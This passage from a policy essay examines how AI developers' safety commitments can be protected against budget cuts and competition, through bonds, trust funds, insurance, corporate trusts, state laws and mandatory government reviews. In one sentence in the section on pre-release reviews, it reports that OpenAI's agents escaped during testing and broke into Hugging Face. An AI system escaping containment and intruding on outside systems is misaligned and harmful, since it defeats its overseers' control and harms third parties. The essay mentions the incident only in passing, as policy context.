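A commitment to spend a fixed share of the research budget on safety also offers little protection in a slump. If a company promised a third and its research budget fell from $4 billion to $2 billion, it could cut safety spending from $1.33 billion to $0.67 billion and still keep its promise. A minimum in dollars or computing units would prevent this. A company could also shrink its research budget on paper by reclassifying capability research as product development, so a rule would have to define research as carefully as it defines safety.

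### Bonds, trust funds and insurance

A safety commitment is more secure when the company hands over the money in advance. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine. If a company fails to restore the land, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the work. The company must post the bond while it still has money and wants the government's permission to mine.

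Some states weakened the device by letting large coal companies guarantee the work with their own finances, which is called self-bonding. In 2015 and 2016, three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt with at least about $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. The guarantee is meant to cover the work if the company fails, but that is when the company is least able to pay.

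Nuclear operators face a similar problem, since a reactor earns nothing once it closes but is expensive to dismantle. American operators must show that they can cover the cost, and most pay into trust funds outside their control. Such a fund can still be too small. In 2020, the British government added about £5 billion to the fund for EDF's nuclear stations because expected costs had risen.

A failed AI developer would leave behind models that somebody has to guard or delete. Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its staff for ASL-3 security, and it has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi. At $1 million per employee, that security would cost between $265 million and $530 million a year. Anthropic could easily put a year's cost into a trust, but a smaller developer, which is more likely to fail, might struggle to do so.

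A developer could protect safety research in the same way by buying the compute in advance. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion for cloud computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. Safety's share of Anthropic's compute in July was roughly 4%. If an independent trust held the right to that share of the purchased capacity, safety research would have about $10 billion of computing that managers looking for savings could not take away, though it would still need researchers to use it.

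Compulsory insurance deals with the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets. An example is the firm described earlier, with $2 billion in assets and a $100 million safety programme that lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by 2 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Value of the programme to the firm | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40 million | No |
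| $10 billion of cover, with a premium that follows the risk | $200 million | Yes |
| $10 billion of cover, with a fixed premium | Close to zero | No |

Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If the premium is the same however careful a firm is, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to be careful. Insurers have little accident data for frontier AI, so they would need to inspect developers or rely on someone else's inspections.

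American nuclear law requires the operator of each large reactor to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion, which gives each operator a financial reason to care whether its competitors are safe. AI developers in a similar pool would have the same reason to press for inspections of one another. But the American scheme limits the industry's liability, so the public would bear much of the cost of the worst accidents. And no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI researchers fear.

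### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has a much larger sum nominally reserved for the public. When it became a public benefit corporation in 2025, its original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company. By early 2026 that stake was worth more than $150 billion. The Foundation has committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to causes that include curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Its first programme was worth $50 million, and it planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026.

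Critics consider a billion dollars far too little. It is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, and if the Foundation paid out 5% a year, as American private foundations generally must, it would give more than $7 billion. They argue that the Foundation should spend early whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing quickly, the Foundation's shares will gain more than it gives away. If the company builds an AI that transforms the world, money spent afterwards may come too late. If the company collapses, most of the Foundation's money will disappear.

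Giving away billions well is difficult. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, directed only a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025. This difficulty is a good reason for a slow first year, but it doesn't explain the lack of a schedule for later years.

A slump in OpenAI's business would squeeze its safety budget and reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares in the company at the same time. The stake therefore has the same defect as a coal company's self-bond, a promise to pay for mine cleanup that is backed only by the company's own finances. If the Foundation sold $10 billion of shares and put the proceeds into government bonds, it could pay for $1 billion of safety research a year for a decade, whatever happened to OpenAI. Its grants could also replace research that OpenAI should pay for itself, so a matching rule would have to keep the company's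 own spending from falling.

Anthropic has set up something similar. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company placed 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, in a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the price of the share sale, but they would lose value just when Anthropic was short of money.

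### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to make its safety commitment hold mainly by giving control of the company to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust owns a single special share that elects four of the seven directors and has no claim on profits. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg lists four, with a fifth seat empty: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In thezvi's view, they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

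The Trust acts only through the directors it chooses. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but directors it appointed could (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The prospectus also gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so they could not order Anthropic to spend more on safety or delay a model.

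The Trust can lose even its board majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October 2026 the Trust had filled three of its four board seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines.

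The share sale did not weaken the Trust's formal power, and it reduced the formal power of outside investors.

| Decision | Before the share sale | After the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven directors | Trust | Trust |
| Two directors | Common shareholders | Founders' share, in practice |
| One director | Holders of preferred shares | Founders' share, in practice |
| Most other shareholder votes | Ordinary and preferred shareholders | Founders' share, with 50.1% |

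The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts of the prospectus, found that the first draft left control with the Trust alone. The founders' share has no expiry date, but it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. If the founders can't reach a majority on a vote, their share follows the public shareholders' votes.

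After it lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so hostile investors could not replace the whole board in one year. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

It is less clear who can overrule the trustees. Lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large majority of stockholders could act as a check on them, and that the required majority would grow over time. On thezvi's reading of the 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees vote through a special class of shares, allotted almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. But loops noted that the trust agreement was still not public in October, so outsiders could not check the exact terms. If thezvi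 is right, the Trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the company's own founders and employees.

In 2026, Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to pause even though the Trust already existed. No public record shows whether the trustees objected. Competition mattered more than shareholder pressure in that decision, so protection from shareholders could not have prevented it.

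The research on coal mines suggests that the founders' control should help more if investors demand cuts after a bad quarter. But the founders have a strong interest in the share price. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the sale price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. Employees also hold shares, and many will be able to sell them within 180 days of the listing. If the price fell, some could leave for a competitor.

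### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a Delaware legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose. Shareholders therefore can't easily sue directors for choosing safety over profit. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had misled them.

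But the law sets no minimum for safety spending, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by an AI accident cannot sue under this rule unless they also own enough stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also suggested that the status might lead some investors to value the shares less highly, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

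OpenAI has stricter terms, because it needed the agreement of state officials to restructure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan in return for several conditions:

- The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
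- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The rule on safety questions is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. A share sale would not by itself end these conditions, and the Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors even as its stake shrank. The attorneys general can also take OpenAI to court, which makes them more independent enforcers than the trustees of a company-designed trust.

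The main weakness is that the boards of the Foundation and the company have nearly the same members, so directors who approved a risky release would largely be supervising themselves. The committee's power to stop a release also doesn't cover the size of the safety budget, so it would not have secured the Superalignment team's compute. That power might have affected the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee was involved.

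OpenAI's non-profit board had full authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but a staff revolt brought him back in November 2023. Safety commitments therefore should not rely on formal control alone, because trustees and directors can use their powers against management only if enough employees will stay afterwards.

### Frontier laws and their revenue thresholds

Laws can make a company's safety commitments legally binding. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will also require outside audits from 2028, which would make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own compliance.

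These laws would not have stopped Anthropic from rewriting its promise to pause. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises but lets them weaken those promises also gives them a reason to promise less. To prevent this, the law itself would have to set a minimum level of safety.

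The fines are also very small for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue in less than ten minutes, on average. A one-week delay could cost far more. The embarrassment of a court finding is probably a bigger threat, especially to a company that markets itself as careful.

The European Union can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching its rules on general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. A fine of that size could outweigh the profit from skipping an expensive precaution, if regulators are likely to detect the breach.

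California's full duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York now uses a similar test, although its legislature first passed a version based on spending more than $100 million on training compute. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical developers, each of which has trained a model powerful enough for the laws to cover.

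| Invented developer | Revenue last year | Training compute so far | Revenue test | Spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | $20 billion | $10 billion | Covered | Covered |
| New, with rich investors | $100 million | $3 billion | Exempt | Covered |
| In decline | $450 million, down from $600 million | $1 billion | No longer covered | Covered |

The revenue test exempts some financially weak companies, including ones that could build dangerous models. It also releases a developer from its duties if revenue falls below the threshold, when a shortage of cash gives the company more reason to cut safety. Such a company also has less to lose in court. California still requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but not to maintain a full safety framework.

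A threshold based on training compute or spending, rather than revenue, would cover small companies that build dangerous systems while still exempting those that don't. The EU already uses training compute, with stricter duties that generally begin when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers have a fair reason for the revenue threshold, since paperwork burdens small companies more. The revenue threshold also makes little difference to today's leading developers, because Anthropic's revenue would have to fall by more than 98% before it was exempt, and xAI belongs to the much larger SpaceX.

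### How governments ease laws on grounds of cost

A law is harder to withdraw than a company's promise, but governments can also back down when its costs are about to begin. The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

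The European Commission had proposed the change to reduce the burden on business and because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Companies can't easily comply with a rule whose details are missing, but the EU could have postponed only the duties that depended on the late standards. The timing also penalised companies that had prepared early, since they had paid for compliance before their competitors needed to. Next time, those companies may wait to see whether the deadline moves.

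The postponement did not cover the EU's duties for frontier models, which had applied since August 2025, so it did not weaken the rules for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is still evidence of how governments respond to the cost of safety rules. Lawmakers could make such a retreat harder by having duties start automatically under temporary standards if the permanent ones are late.

### Mandatory reviews before release

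The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) partial control over a developer's decision to release a model. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

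President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also allows up to 30 days of government access, but only if the developer agrees, and it rules out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

A compulsory review would reduce competitive pressure, because every developer the law covered would face the same wait. It would have given the government a formal say over the release of Astra. It would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release. It would also slow the race less than a limit on training would, because a developer could build its next model while the NSA examined the current one.

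The bill also has a loophole that makes safety depend on the public budget. If the government misses the review deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. Suppose the NSA had enough experts to review four models in 60 days and developers submitted six. Two could go on sale without a completed review. Congress could cause the same result by cutting the agency's staff, without amending the law.

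### Protecting the budgets of testing centres

A multi-year budget lets a testing centre hire permanent experts, but it can also fix funding at too low a level. Britain's four-year plan for AISI did both, and ministers could still move the money elsewhere. Establishing a centre permanently in law, as the CAISI bill would, makes it harder for a president to close but doesn't guarantee its yearly funding.

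A spending floor gives more protection if it covers the body that does the safety work. The 2026 floor for NIST's AI work left out CAISI. A better floor would include CAISI and set requirements for it, for example that it employ at least 40 technical experts and publish a summary for every major American model it tests.

The Senate's 2027 proposal for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, comes closer to this. MeriTalk reports that the proposal calls for at least ten regional offices, a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for every state or territory, and more than $60 million to fill critical posts. The agency could not meet those terms by shifting salaries between accounts.

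Industry fees provide income outside the ordinary budget. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their new medicines. According to PolicyRisk, the yearly total may not exceed the actual cost of the reviews, and the agency may spend the money only as Congress allows. The law also earmarks part of the fees for hiring.

Fees give Congress an incentive to cut its own contribution and let companies pay instead. To discourage this, the drug law requires the FDA to refund the fees unless public funding for its salaries and expenses, excluding fees, is at least the adjusted 1997 level. A similar rule covers the agency's food-safety fees, with 2009 as the base year. If Congress restores the funding later in the same year, the agency may resume collecting the food-safety fees, according to the text published by GovInfo.

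The example below applies the idea to a testing centre that receives $10 million from Congress and $40 million in fees from developers.

| | Congress pays $10 million | Congress pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fees without a funding condition | $50 million in total | $40 million in total |
| Fees with a funding condition | $50 million in total | $0 |

With the condition in place, a cut that saves Congress $10 million costs the centre $50 million. Legislators would have to close the centre openly instead of reducing its public funding unnoticed. They might still close it, or miss the required funding level by accident during a budget dispute. A rule that reduced the fees gradually would be less dangerous but would also deter cuts less.

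The value of a spending floor depends on how it is adjusted over time. An older version of the drug-fee provisions in the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* raised the 1997 amount by the growth in consumer prices or in domestic government spending, whichever was lower. If prices rose by 20% and domestic spending by 10%, the floor would rise by only 10% and lose about 8% of its purchasing power. General austerity could therefore lower the floor in real terms. A floor that tracked a testing centre's own costs, including computing and salaries for AI experts, would protect the centre better.

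Fees also make a regulator depend on the companies it examines. That dependence is less worrying when the law sets the amount and every developer must pay, whatever the tests find. OpenAI and Anthropic can decide whether to renew their credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory, but a developer could not withhold a fee required by law after an unwelcome result. Companies could still lobby for easier reviews whenever the fee law came up for renewal, as the one for drugs does every five years.
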